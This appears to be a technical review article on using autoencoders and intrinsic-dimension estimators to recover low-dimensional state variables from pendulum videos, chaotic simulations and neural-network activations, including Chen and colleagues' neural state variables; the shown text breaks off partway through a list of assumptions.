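# Interpreting neural networks through learned low-dimensional state representations

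## Background: system states, autoencoders and the dynamics of a neural network

A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change over time. A swinging pendulum is one of the simplest. Each frame of a video of it, at 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, holds 49,152 numbers, but a physicist needs only two to describe the motion, the angle of the arm and its angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing). Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that the frame is also incomplete. A picture of the arm at the bottom of its swing looks the same whether the arm is moving left, moving right or hanging still, so a single frame does not show the velocity.

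Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Thousands or millions of internal numbers change while a network processes an input, and a list of them gives little idea of what the network will do next. Some researchers have therefore treated this activity much as Chen and colleagues treat the video. They record it, compress it with an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer), and study how the compressed description changes over time.

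### States and the rule of change

The state of a system is the set of quantities which, given the rule of change and any outside input, fix what the system does next. A state variable is one number in a complete and non-redundant description of the state. If time advances in steps, the rule is a function F that turns each state into its successor:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

If an external input u(t) acts on the system, F takes it as a second argument: x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). The path of successive states is called a trajectory. Each state of the pendulum is a point on a plane whose axes are angle and angular velocity, and a frictionless swing traces a closed loop on that plane.

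The same system can be described by many sets of state variables. With suitable units, one could replace the angle and the velocity with their sum and difference, since either pair can be calculated from the other. Chen and colleagues offer the arm's kinetic and potential energy as another alternative, but these are not quite a complete set. They are the same on either side of the resting position and for motion in either direction, so they do not fully determine what happens next.

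A state also differs from a measurement of it. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* separates the two in the simplest model of brain activity, a linear one. One equation, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), updates the state, and another, y(t) = Cx(t) + d, converts the state into what the instruments record, such as the number of impulses from each neuron. For the pendulum, x is the angle and velocity, and y is the video frame. Someone who has only the video must infer x from y.

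Friction makes the pendulum's state spiral in towards rest, whatever its first push, except when the arm is balanced exactly upright. The resting state is an attractor, which Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An attractor can also be a closed loop that the system repeats indefinitely (a limit cycle), or a chaotic set, on which small differences between states grow until prediction fails. If a system has several attractors, its starting state determines which one it reaches. Khona and Fiete also note that attractors usually have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. This is one reason to expect that a system with very many measurable quantities might settle into behaviour that a few variables can describe.

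Attractors can store a memory. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a one-bit memory whose output must match the sign of the latest input pulse. A single state variable with two stable resting values, one for each sign, is enough. A large enough pulse carries the state over the unstable point between them. The system remembers the last pulse because the state stays where that pulse left it.

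In *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, Prokop and Gelens (2026) identify three aims for the study of dynamical systems: forecasting, mapping which variables act on which, and finding the system's steady states, oscillations and transitions. Knowing the rule F would make all three possible. One common family of methods fits equations to recorded variables by regression, but they note that these methods cannot by themselves reveal whether the recordings include every relevant state variable. Researchers therefore have to choose the variables first, without knowing which ones are relevant when the system is unfamiliar.

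### Compression, linear and nonlinear

Finding a short description also matters for practical reasons. Sampling an interval of length one at a spacing of 0.01 takes 100 points, but sampling a five-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10 billion (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*). Learning a rule of change directly on 49,152 pixel values would be infeasible if the values varied independently.

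The standard linear method is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average from the data and then finds the direction along which the data vary most. Next it finds the direction of greatest remaining variation that is uncorrelated with the one before, and so on. The user keeps the first few directions and describes each data point by its coordinates along them. To approximately reconstruct a data point, one multiplies each direction by its coordinate, adds the results and puts the average back.

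PCA works well if the data lie near a flat surface, but often they do not. For example, the weight on a pendulum arm of length one is at (sin θ, −cos θ), where θ is the arm's angle, so it moves along an arc as θ changes. One number locates a point on the arc (its intrinsic dimension is one), but no straight line contains the arc, so PCA needs two directions. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the similar example of a rolled-up sheet, which a linear projection has difficulty unfolding but a nonlinear method can describe with two numbers for each point.

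An autoencoder is such a method. It consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder E turns a data point x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x), the latent variables, and the decoder D turns z back into something of the original size. (By convention x stands here for a data point, and no longer for a state.) Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the loss

‖D(E(x)) − x‖²

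averaged over the data: the squared distance between each data point and its reconstruction. Since z is shorter than x, plain copying is impossible, and the error falls only if z carries whatever distinguishes one data point from another. On the pendulum's arc a perfect solution exists as long as the arm never swings over the top. E computes the angle from the position, D computes (sin θ, −cos θ) from the angle, and the loss is zero.

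Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) call this a compressing autoencoder in *Transformer Dynamics* to distinguish it from a sparse autoencoder, whose middle layer is usually wider than the data but has only a few units active at a time. Their encoder reduces 4,096 numbers to two through a series of layers, each smaller than the last by the same ratio.

If E and D are both linear, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA but not the same axes, as *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) explains. Multiplying z by any invertible matrix leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder undoes the multiplication. A nonlinear autoencoder has even more freedom, because the transformation of z can be any invertible function. A low loss therefore shows that the latent variables together hold enough information to rebuild the data, but it is no evidence that any one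 of them is meaningful on its own. Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, notes that even the variables Chen and colleagues recover from video have no units, and that an expert must still interpret them.

The gain over PCA can still be large. Chen and colleagues estimated the pendulum's angle from two learned latent variables with an average error of about 6 degrees. The error was about 20 degrees at best when they used two principal components of a larger internal description of the same video.

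### Reproducing the present and predicting the next observation

The loss above compares the network's output with its input. One can instead train the network to predict the next observation, using the loss ‖D(E(x(t))) − x(t+1)‖². This changes what the latent variables have to contain.

Suppose both kinds of autoencoder receive single frames of the pendulum. The autoencoder that reproduces its input can reach a low error with the angle alone, since the angle determines the picture. Its latent description can therefore omit the velocity, which is half of the state, while the error stays low. The autoencoder that predicts cannot do well with any latent description, because its input does not contain the velocity. Chen and colleagues solve this problem by giving the network two consecutive frames, which together show how fast the arm is moving, and training it to output the following two.

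The two kinds also differ in what they can leave out. If the background flickers at random, an autoencoder that reproduces the picture must use part of its narrow layer to encode the flicker. A network that predicts the next frame can drop it, because the present flicker doesn't help with the prediction. Prediction is therefore closer to the definition of a state, which is about what happens next. Neither loss guarantees a correct model, though. Versteeg and colleagues warn that, in models of brain recordings, even near-perfect reconstruction of the activity does not imply that the model has the right rule of change.

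### What changes in a neural network, and along which clock

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation. Training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. The activations at one point in the computation form a vector, and researchers usually treat this vector, or a collection of such vectors, as the network's state.

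A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a state vector with each new item. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes this vector as holding the memory across steps. A convolutional network, common for images, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The first layer responds to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these over larger areas. The encoder and decoder of Chen and colleagues are both convolutional networks.

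The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Every layer performs two operations. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, with x^l for the vector as it enters layer l:

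x^mid = x^l + attention(x^l)

x^(l+1) = x^mid + feedforward(x^mid)

The residual stream is the vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that Fernando and Guitchounts study, it has 4,096 entries per token and passes through 32 layers.

Describing the "dynamics" of any of these networks requires specifying the index along which its state changes. At least four indices could serve as time.

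Recurrent networks are the clearest case of neural networks as dynamical systems. They apply the same weights at every step, so the state x follows a rule x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where u is the input, and the terms "trajectory" and "attractor" apply directly. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines recurrent networks that learned to imitate processes that jump at random between hidden states. Without input, the network's state settles at a single fixed point. Random input keeps it moving around closed orbits, where it moves slowly through some regions and quickly between them.

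Transformers have no built-in time of this sort, as Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge, so they treat each layer as a time step. The residual stream's update, h + f(h), resembles a step of Euler's method, which approximates a smooth curve by short straight steps. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites this resemblance as the reason for treating a pass through the layers as a trajectory. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear map to the steps between layers. The analogy has weak points. Each layer normally has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. One token's vector is not a complete state, because attention draws on the vectors of other tokens. An attractor is where states eventually flow, so the concept is hard to apply to a system that stops after 32 steps. In many convolutional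 networks, the vector changes size between layers, so successive states do not share a space.

A language model's state changes from token to token as it reads or writes text. The model resembles a recurrent network in that it applies the same weights to every token, but an ordinary transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens in its context, and the information it must store grows with each new one. Models that reason in vectors before producing words come closest to having a compact state that changes over time. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats such reasoning as a trajectory and measures how large its steps are, how consistently they keep their direction, and how stable they are.

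What belongs to a network's state depends on the timescale. On the slowest one, where each step is a training step, the state consists of the weights and any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and each batch of examples is an input. Khona and Fiete make a similar point about brains, where the connections between neurons count as fixed parameters over short times and as variables over long ones.

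### What a short description would be good for

Fernando and Guitchounts take understanding a network to mean, roughly, being able to predict how changing its input or the model itself would affect its output. With a few state variables and a known rule for how they change, such predictions would take little computation, and someone could check where the network's states can lead without trying every input.

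Whether networks have such a description depends on three questions. Can their states be compressed, and if so, to how many numbers? Are the numbers an autoencoder produces the governing variables, as angle and velocity are for the pendulum, or only a convenient summary of the recordings? And does a method that works on filmed pendulums carry over to neural networks, where the observer has to choose what counts as a time step and, unlike with the pendulum, nobody knows the right answer in advance?

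## How many variables a system needs

Building an autoencoder requires choosing the width of its middle layer. If the layer is too narrow, different states receive the same code, and if it is too wide, some latent variables are redundant and together they no longer resemble a set of state variables. The natural choice is the number of variables the system has, but this number is unknown for an unfamiliar system, and "number of variables" can mean more than one thing.

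### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Researchers who record from many neurons often report the "dimensionality" of the activity, but they do not all measure the same quantity. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes two meanings. The intrinsic dimension of a set of states is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a state's position within the set. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to contain the set.

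A flat ring of points is like the pendulum's arc: a single angle θ locates every point, but the embedding dimension is two. Now suppose that each point has ten coordinates instead:

cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 5θ, sin 5θ

This is still a closed curve, and one angle locates every point, but the curve now twists through ten directions. If the points are evenly spread in θ, the ten coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, so PCA assigns a tenth of the variance to each of ten components. Many studies keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance, commonly 80%. For this curve, that rule gives eight, which is neither its intrinsic nor its embedding dimension.

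Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar curve in the brain. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded mouse neurons that track which way the head is pointing, while the animals foraged and while they slept. The activity lay on a ring, and the position on the ring matched the head's direction. The ring's intrinsic dimension was one, but it was twisted like an elastic band, so its embedding dimension was much larger.

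Jazayeri and Ostojic hypothesize that the intrinsic dimension reflects what the activity encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how other circuits use it. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs can extract cos θ from either the flat ring or the ten-coordinate ring, but it can extract cos 5θ only from the ten-coordinate ring. They say that direct evidence for some versions of the hypothesis is still lacking.

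The intrinsic dimension is the more relevant of the two for finding state variables, but it describes only the states that a system visits in the data. For example, a frictionless pendulum that repeats the same swing traces a closed loop with an intrinsic dimension of one. Only swings of many different sizes fill the plane of angle and angular velocity, so recordings of a single repeated swing would suggest too few state variables.

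### Counting neighbours

If points are scattered evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in a volume it grows eightfold. In general, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^m, where m is the intrinsic dimension. This holds even if the set twists through many directions, as long as r is small enough for the set to look flat.

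Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a widely used estimator. Let T_j be the distance from a chosen point to its j-th nearest neighbour. If the number of neighbours within r is about c·r^m, where c depends on the local density, then j ≈ c·T_j^m and k ≈ c·T_k^m. Dividing one by the other removes c, and taking logarithms gives

log(T_k/T_j) ≈ (1/m) log(k/j)

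When k is large, the average of log(k/j) over the nearer neighbours is close to one. The average log ratio of the distances is therefore close to 1/m, so its reciprocal is approximately m.

Levina and Bickel reach the same result by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the m that makes the observed distances most probable. They imagine a sphere that grows around the chosen point and treat each neighbour it meets as a random event. At radius t these events occur at the rate c·m·t^(m−1), the derivative of c·t^m. If the sphere has met N neighbours by the time its radius is R, the log-likelihood is

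N log c + N log m + (m − 1) Σ log T_j − c·R^m

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to c is zero, which gives c·R^m = N. The derivative with respect to m is also zero, and after replacing c·R^m with N this becomes N/m = Σ log(R/T_j). With R set to the distance of the k-th neighbour, the estimate is

m̂ = [ (1/(k − 2)) Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1

Maximizing the likelihood gives k − 1, but Levina and Bickel suggest k − 2 because the reciprocal of a random average tends to be too large. With k − 2, the estimate is correct on average in large samples, and its variance is m²/(k − 3).

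In a plane, the number of neighbours within distance r of a point should grow as r², so five ideally spaced neighbours would lie at distances √1, √2, √3, √4 and √5. Dividing √5 by each of the first four distances and taking natural logarithms gives 0.80, 0.46, 0.26 and 0.11, which sum to 1.63. The estimate of the dimension is 3/1.63, or about 1.84, and the true value is 2. With 20 neighbours spaced in the same way, the estimate is 2.05.

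Chen and colleagues use this estimator for the videos described earlier, but the formula in their preprint omits the reciprocal. Without it, the formula would give 1.63/3, or 0.54, for the plane, and the result would fall as the dimension rose. The original formula includes the reciprocal, as do the versions in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* by Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) and in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). The omission is probably a misprint, since Chen and colleagues report accurate results for the systems whose dimension they already knew.

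The estimate at a single point is unreliable. With a true dimension of 2 and 20 neighbours, the variance formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. Levina and Bickel therefore average the estimates over all points. MacKay and Ghahramani later proposed averaging the reciprocals of the estimates instead, then taking the reciprocal of the result, which Binnie and colleagues describe as a significant improvement when there are few neighbours. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) derives the same average from the distribution of the distance ratios, which also gives a measure of uncertainty.

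### Noise, scale and sample size

The estimate depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours used around each point. Levina and Bickel tested the estimator on a five-dimensional cloud of normally distributed points. The estimate was much too high for the smallest values of k, close to 5 from about k = 10, and too low for large values. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) attributes the error at large k to the assumption of constant density, which fails over a wide neighbourhood. Levina and Bickel chose to average the estimates for k from 10 to 20. With 1,000 points on a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, this gave 2.1.

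Noise makes the choice of scale harder. If points along a line are each displaced slightly in a random direction, they still look like a line from a distance, but at distances smaller than the displacements they fill the space around it. Levina and Bickel reproduced this with a five-dimensional cloud, which they squeezed towards a line by increasing the correlation between its coordinates. When the correlation was high, 100 points looked like a line, while 2,000 filled the space around it. More data can therefore raise the estimated dimension, because it brings the nearest neighbours closer together, into the range where noise dominates. The GRIDE method can reduce this effect by using more distant neighbours, but curvature and uneven density then distort the estimate more.

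The estimates for real and rendered images were less clear. For 698 pictures of an artificial face, with changes in lighting and two angles of view, Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 4.3, where one might expect 3. For 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, they estimated 3.1. They consider both values reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basic pictures, such as a front view and a profile. But this argument seems to concern the embedding dimension. Frames that depend on one angle form a curve, no matter how many pictures it takes to span them. Noise, or sharp bends in the curve between nearby frames, would explain the excess more naturally.

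In high dimensions, estimates of the number of variables are usually too low. No realistic sample fills such a space densely, so a point's nearest neighbours are far away, and the set no longer looks flat or uniform at that distance. Almost every point is also close to the boundary and lacks neighbours on one side. A disc has 81% of its area within nine tenths of its radius, but a 50-dimensional ball has only about 0.5% of its volume within that fraction of its radius. Levina and Bickel found that this edge effect was small compared with the effect of having too few points. Binnie and colleagues, however, often found overestimates for data sampled from sets of rotations.

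Levina and Bickel thought that calibrating the estimator on data of known dimension could not correct the error, because the bias depends on how the points are distributed as well as on how many there are. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), however, presents a method, L2N2, that relies on such calibration. L2N2 averages a double logarithm of the ratio between two neighbour distances. In large samples, this average is a linear function of log m. The slope and intercept are different in small samples, so the method fits both once for each sample size and reuses them for any kind of data.

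Data from chaotic systems would be a demanding test for such a correction, because they cover the set of states very unevenly. In *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023) applied the Levina-Bickel estimator to simulations of chaotic systems. For two simulations of a chaotic wave equation, it gave 3.99 and 7.00, where other methods indicate 8 and 18. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, it gave 2.09. The Lorenz attractor is a fractal with a dimension only slightly above two, so the estimator may have measured the attractor quite well, although predicting the system still requires three variables.

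A curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so a single number could always label the recorded states. Binnie and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying set rather than the dataset, and that any estimate relies on an assumption about how sharply that set can bend. They also found that settings tuned to do well on benchmark data often overfit and may not carry over to other data. It therefore makes sense to compare several scales and methods before trusting a single estimate.

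### What a continuous encoder cannot do

An autoencoder may fail even if its number of latent variables exactly equals the intrinsic dimension. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) proves several results about why, and the unit circle illustrates the main one.

A circle has dimension one, but any continuous encoder E that maps each of its points to a single number gives some pair of opposite points the same code. The networks in ordinary autoencoders are continuous, meaning that they give nearby points nearby codes. For a point x and its opposite −x, the difference between the codes is E(x) − E(−x). Moving x halfway round the circle swaps the two points and reverses the sign of this difference. Since the difference changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way.

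The decoder can return only one point for that code. The two originals are a distance of 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them. This holds for every continuous encoder and decoder, regardless of size or training. An autoencoder that always returns the centre of the circle has an error of exactly 1 everywhere, so training cannot achieve a lower worst-case error.

The average error can still be made arbitrarily small. An encoder can measure the angle around most of the circle, then run back through all the codes to its starting value within a small gap. Reconstruction is perfect outside the gap. If the gap covers 1% of the circle, the average squared error is at most 0.04, because no two points on the circle are more than 2 apart. A narrower gap reduces the error further.

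Training produces such gaps in practice. Kvalheim and Sontag trained a network to compress each point on a circle to one number and to learn a simple motion in which points drift away from the far left and right towards the top and bottom. The encoder gave distinct codes to all but about 0.5% of the circle. The gap lay next to the rightmost point, where the true system has an unstable resting state but the learned one had none. So a tiny gap can remove a feature of the dynamics that someone might be looking for.

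Floryan and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, show how easy it is to miss that an autoencoder has too few latent variables. They trained one with a single latent variable on 20 evenly spaced points of a circle, and it reconstructed them extremely well. When they passed 10,000 points through it, a gap appeared between two of the training points. A system that moves round the circle would cross this gap on every turn.

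The circle is one case of a general theorem about manifolds, which are sets that look flat at close range. The theorem covers manifolds that are finite in extent and have no edge, such as a circle or a sphere. If an autoencoder has as many latent variables as such a manifold has dimensions, its worst error is at least a positive number called the manifold's reach. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold. For the unit circle, it is 1. As with the circle, the average error has no such lower limit.

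Kvalheim and Sontag prove that when an autoencoder has fewer latent variables than the manifold has dimensions, every patch of the manifold has its own positive lower limit on the worst error. The errors are therefore no longer confined to a gap. An autoencoder with one latent variable, for example, cannot encode even a small piece of a surface without loss.

For some systems, prediction can work around the gap. The decoder can wrap an infinite line around the circle, for instance by turning φ into (cos φ, sin φ), while the latent state φ keeps increasing as the system rotates. Prediction then requires the encoder only for the starting state, and can stay exact for all later times unless that state lies in the gap. Kvalheim and Sontag prove this for a class of closed manifolds that includes the circle and the torus but not the sphere. The disadvantage is that the same physical state has a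 new latent value after every turn.

### Why a torus needs three latent variables and a pendulum only two

A continuous encoder and decoder can reproduce every state exactly if and only if the set of states fits into the latent space without tearing or overlapping. If the only thing that varies is an angle that can take any value around a full circle, the system therefore needs two latent variables, such as the angle's sine and cosine.

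The possible positions of two independently turning clock hands form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One hand's angle runs around the ring and the other's runs around the tube. The torus is two-dimensional, but it is a closed surface and cannot be flattened onto a plane without overlaps, so a lossless code needs three latent variables, such as the coordinates of a point on the doughnut.

A pendulum that can swing over the top also has two state variables, but only one of them is circular. The angular velocity lies on a line, so the states form a cylinder. A cylinder does fit into a plane, as a flat ring. One can place each state at the polar angle θ and at a distance e^v from the centre, where v is the angular velocity:

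(e^v cos θ, e^v sin θ)

Two latent variables are enough for the pendulum, although in this encoding neither is the angle or the velocity. States with zero velocity lie on the unit circle, those moving in one direction lie outside it, and those moving in the other direction lie inside.

By a theorem of Whitney, a smooth manifold of dimension m always fits into a space of dimension 2m, so the number of variables needed is at most twice the intrinsic dimension. For example, a ring that twists through ten directions has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of ten, but an autoencoder can encode it without loss in two latent variables. Zeng and colleagues use "embedding dimension" for the number of latent variables, which can confuse readers who compare their results with PCA.

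### Overlapping charts

Geographers face the same problem with the globe and solve it with an atlas, in which each map covers one region and overlaps with its neighbours. Floryan and Graham do this with autoencoders. Their method first groups the data points into clusters and extends each cluster slightly into its neighbours. It then trains one autoencoder per cluster, which provides the local coordinates (a chart), and a second network that predicts the next latent state within that chart. When a predicted state enters another chart's region, the method decodes it with the old autoencoder, encodes it with the new one and continues.

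On the circle, this gives a true one-dimensional description. For a particle moving over a torus, Floryan and Graham used six charts with two latent variables each, though three charts would have been enough. The learned motion was about 0.5% too slow in one direction and 0.5% too fast in the other. The true path never repeats, and one trained model's path did not repeat over 50,000 steps. Most of the other models eventually settled into a repeating cycle, in ten cases with periods between 418 and 1,892 steps. Small errors in the learned rule can change the long-term behaviour even when the number of variables is right.

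The largest example is a rotating spiral wave in a simulated chemical reaction. The wave repeats the same cycle of patterns, so its states form a closed loop, but each snapshot contains 20,402 numbers. A model with three charts reduced each snapshot to one latent variable. After training on 10 time units, the model predicted the pattern at 250 time units with an error in speed of about 0.4%.

The comparison with a single autoencoder is most informative for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable flame fronts and other patterns. Floryan and Graham chose a setting in which the pattern stays nearly still for a while, then suddenly flips to its opposite. With six charts, the reconstruction error stopped falling at three latent variables. By Whitney's theorem, a single autoencoder with six latent variables should then suffice. But its reconstruction error was ten times that of the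 six-chart model, with about the same number of trainable weights, and the dynamics learned from it settled into a state that the real system never reaches.

Floryan and Graham suggest that local shapes are easier to learn than global ones. They also point out that rare events have little influence on the training of a single autoencoder, because they contribute little to its average loss. But the six-chart model needed rescaled coordinates and additional training data from outside the attractor, and many versions still produced regular cycles instead of irregular flips. There is no rule for the number of charts, which Floryan and Graham choose by trial and error or from what they know about the system.

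### Finding the number during training

One can also estimate the number of latent variables by training many autoencoders with middle layers of different widths and looking for the width beyond which the error stops falling. This takes a lot of computation, and in complex systems the error often falls gradually, with no clear point where it levels off. Zeng and colleagues instead train a single autoencoder whose middle layer is deliberately too wide.

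An ordinary autoencoder of this kind uses all the latent variables available to it. Zeng and colleagues add several linear layers between the encoder and the decoder and train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Several linear layers can compute only what a single one could, but they change how the network learns. Gradient descent on a stack of linear layers tends towards solutions of low rank, which use few independent directions, though researchers do not yet fully understand why. In a simplified, fully linear autoencoder, Zeng and colleagues show that training approaches a low-rank solution faster when there are more of these layers. Without weight decay, however, some unnecessary directions never shrink.

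After training, the number of variables is estimated by counting the singular values of the latent variables' covariance that are not close to zero. These values measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. For random five-dimensional data in a 20-dimensional space, the values after the fifth fell to about 10^−16. Linear layers without weight decay produced a smaller drop, and weight decay without linear layers had little effect.

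The method gave three variables for the Lorenz system, which Zeng and colleagues had wrapped around a spiral so that it spanned four recorded quantities. For the torus, it gave three when they trained on the whole surface and two when they trained on separate patches, as the topology requires. For the spiral wave, it gave two. This agrees with the single variable Floryan and Graham found in each local chart, because a closed loop needs two variables in a global code.

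Another test used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation in chaotic settings, the same wave simulations on which the Levina-Bickel estimator fell short. For a domain of length 22, the method found 8 variables, which agrees with several earlier analyses that used the equation itself. It found 18 for a length of 44 and 28 for a length of 66, and this roughly linear growth also matches earlier work. Using only the 8 variables, a model of the dynamics predicted the length-22 system accurately for nearly 50 time units. That is long for a chaotic system, since small errors in this one grow substantially within about 20 time units.

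The count of 8 variables was stable over a wide range of settings, but it became unreliable when Zeng and colleagues combined many linear layers with strong weight decay. The method worked well with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, but sometimes gave spurious results with the standard Adam optimiser and an equivalent penalty. The researchers could recognise a wrong count in these simulations because they had an independent answer to compare it with.

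## Recovering state variables from video of physical systems

Programs that search data for physical laws go back to BACON in the 1970s, but Kramer points out that a person had to choose the variables first. Chen and colleagues tried to automate that choice in "Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data" (*Nature Computational Science*, 2022). Their method uses only video to estimate how many state variables a system has, then computes a set of them, which they call neural state variables. The numbers below come from the 2021 preprint and its appendix.

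### Nine systems and a network that predicts video

Chen and colleagues simulated four systems: a disc moving round a circle at constant speed, a single pendulum, a spiral wave in a chemical reaction, and an elastic double pendulum (a rigid arm hanging from a spring). They filmed three more: a rigid double pendulum, a swing stick (an ornament with two pivoting rods), and an air dancer (a small figure that flops about above a fan). They took videos of the last two, a lava lamp and a fire, from YouTube.

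Each simulated pendulum was run 1,200 times from random starting positions and velocities, so the recordings cover much of the state space. For the rigid double pendulum, there were 100 videos of about 15 seconds each. The researchers cut these to 11 seconds, partly because the motion becomes more predictable as the pendulum loses energy.

The first network receives two consecutive frames (98,304 numbers) and predicts the next two. Its latent vector has 8,192 entries in one version and 64 in another. Chen and colleagues checked the predictions by measuring the arm's angle in them with ordinary image processing. For the single pendulum, the average error was 0.22 degrees, compared with 10.09 for repeating the last frames and 0.67 for assuming that the arm keeps its current speed. The error in angular velocity was 19 degrees per second, about half that of either baseline, so the network must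 have learned something about how the arm accelerates. It predicted the pendulum's energy less accurately than repeating the last frames did, but energy hardly changes between frames, so that baseline is already accurate.

### Why narrowing the first network fails

Chen and colleagues tried retraining the first network with fewer and fewer latent variables, but its predictions deteriorated long before the number of latent variables reached the true number of state variables. They attribute this to the optimisation not converging to a satisfactory solution.

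Their own remedy supports this diagnosis. They keep the wide network and train a second autoencoder to reproduce its latent vectors through a layer with exactly as many units as the system has variables. For the rigid double pendulum, the two networks together compute

frames → 64 latent variables → 4 state variables → 64 latent variables → next frames

and the predicted frames are still accurate. This chain is itself a predictive autoencoder with a four-unit middle layer, so four numbers are enough to carry the information. Training on pixels with a narrow layer from the start did not find such a solution. The chain also has more layers around its narrowest point than the network that failed, and this may have helped as well.

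Topology does not explain the failure, because four latent variables can represent every state of the double pendulum without tearing or overlap. The pendulum's two angles form a torus, and its two angular velocities form a plane. A torus with some thickness fits into three-dimensional space, so position within the thickness can represent one velocity and a fourth dimension can represent the other.

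### Four variables, six variables and a rounding rule

Chen and colleagues choose the width of the second autoencoder by applying the Levina-Bickel estimator to the first network's latent vectors. They report 4 variables for the rigid double pendulum (two angles and two angular velocities) and 6 for the elastic one, which adds the stretch of the spring and its rate of change. Both numbers are correct, but Chen and colleagues rounded them to the nearest even integer. The appendix gives the unrounded estimates for the six systems whose number of state variables is known.

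| System | Known number | Estimate | Nearest integer | Nearest even integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Spiral wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Ordinary rounding would give 5 for all three of the more complex systems. Chen and colleagues justify rounding to even numbers by noting that positions and velocities come in pairs. This is true of pendulums, but it relies on knowledge of mechanics and does not hold for every system. The Lorenz system, for example, has three variables. The rule also makes it easier to get the right answer, because it leaves only three possible answers for systems with two to six variables.

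The estimates separate simple systems from complex ones. In its announcement of the journal article, Columbia Engineering describes them as correct to within one variable and gives the same 2.05 for the single pendulum. The estimates distinguish four variables from six less reliably, since those for the swing stick and the elastic pendulum differ by only 0.45. Chen and colleagues also tried four other estimators, and all gave the elastic pendulum fewer than 5.4 variables. Both overestimates in the table come from filmed systems, where camera noise and changes in lighting may have added apparent dimensions.

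The known number of state variables is debatable for the spiral wave, since Floryan and Graham needed only one variable per chart for a similar wave. The number is not known for the air dancer, the lava lamp or the fire. Chen and colleagues say only that the ranking of the estimates is intuitive.

Two of the researchers later dropped the even-number rule. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) average the estimates from the 64-entry and 8,192-entry latent vectors and round to the nearest integer. For the same rigid double pendulum they obtain 4.39, which rounds to the correct value, 4. For a simulated fluid flow past a cylinder they obtain 2.52, which they round to 3, whereas the old rule would have given 2.

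### Long predictions through few variables

A one-step model can predict further ahead by taking its own output as the next input. Each step adds error, and the predicted frames often blur or fade into an empty background. Chen and colleagues measure this degradation with a reject ratio, the share of predicted frames at each step from which image processing can no longer extract the physical variables.

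Models with 8,192 or 64 latent variables produced stable rollouts for systems with at most two state variables, but their rollouts of the two double pendulums became unstable. When each step also passed through the four or six neural state variables, the frames remained usable for much longer.

The appendix offers an argument for why this happens. Let E be the combined encoder, which turns frames into neural state variables, and D the combined decoder, which turns these into the next frames. Chen and colleagues make two assumptions:

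1. A prediction that starts from a real frame lies within a distance ε of some real frame.
2. Every code that occurs during a rollout is also the code of some real frame.

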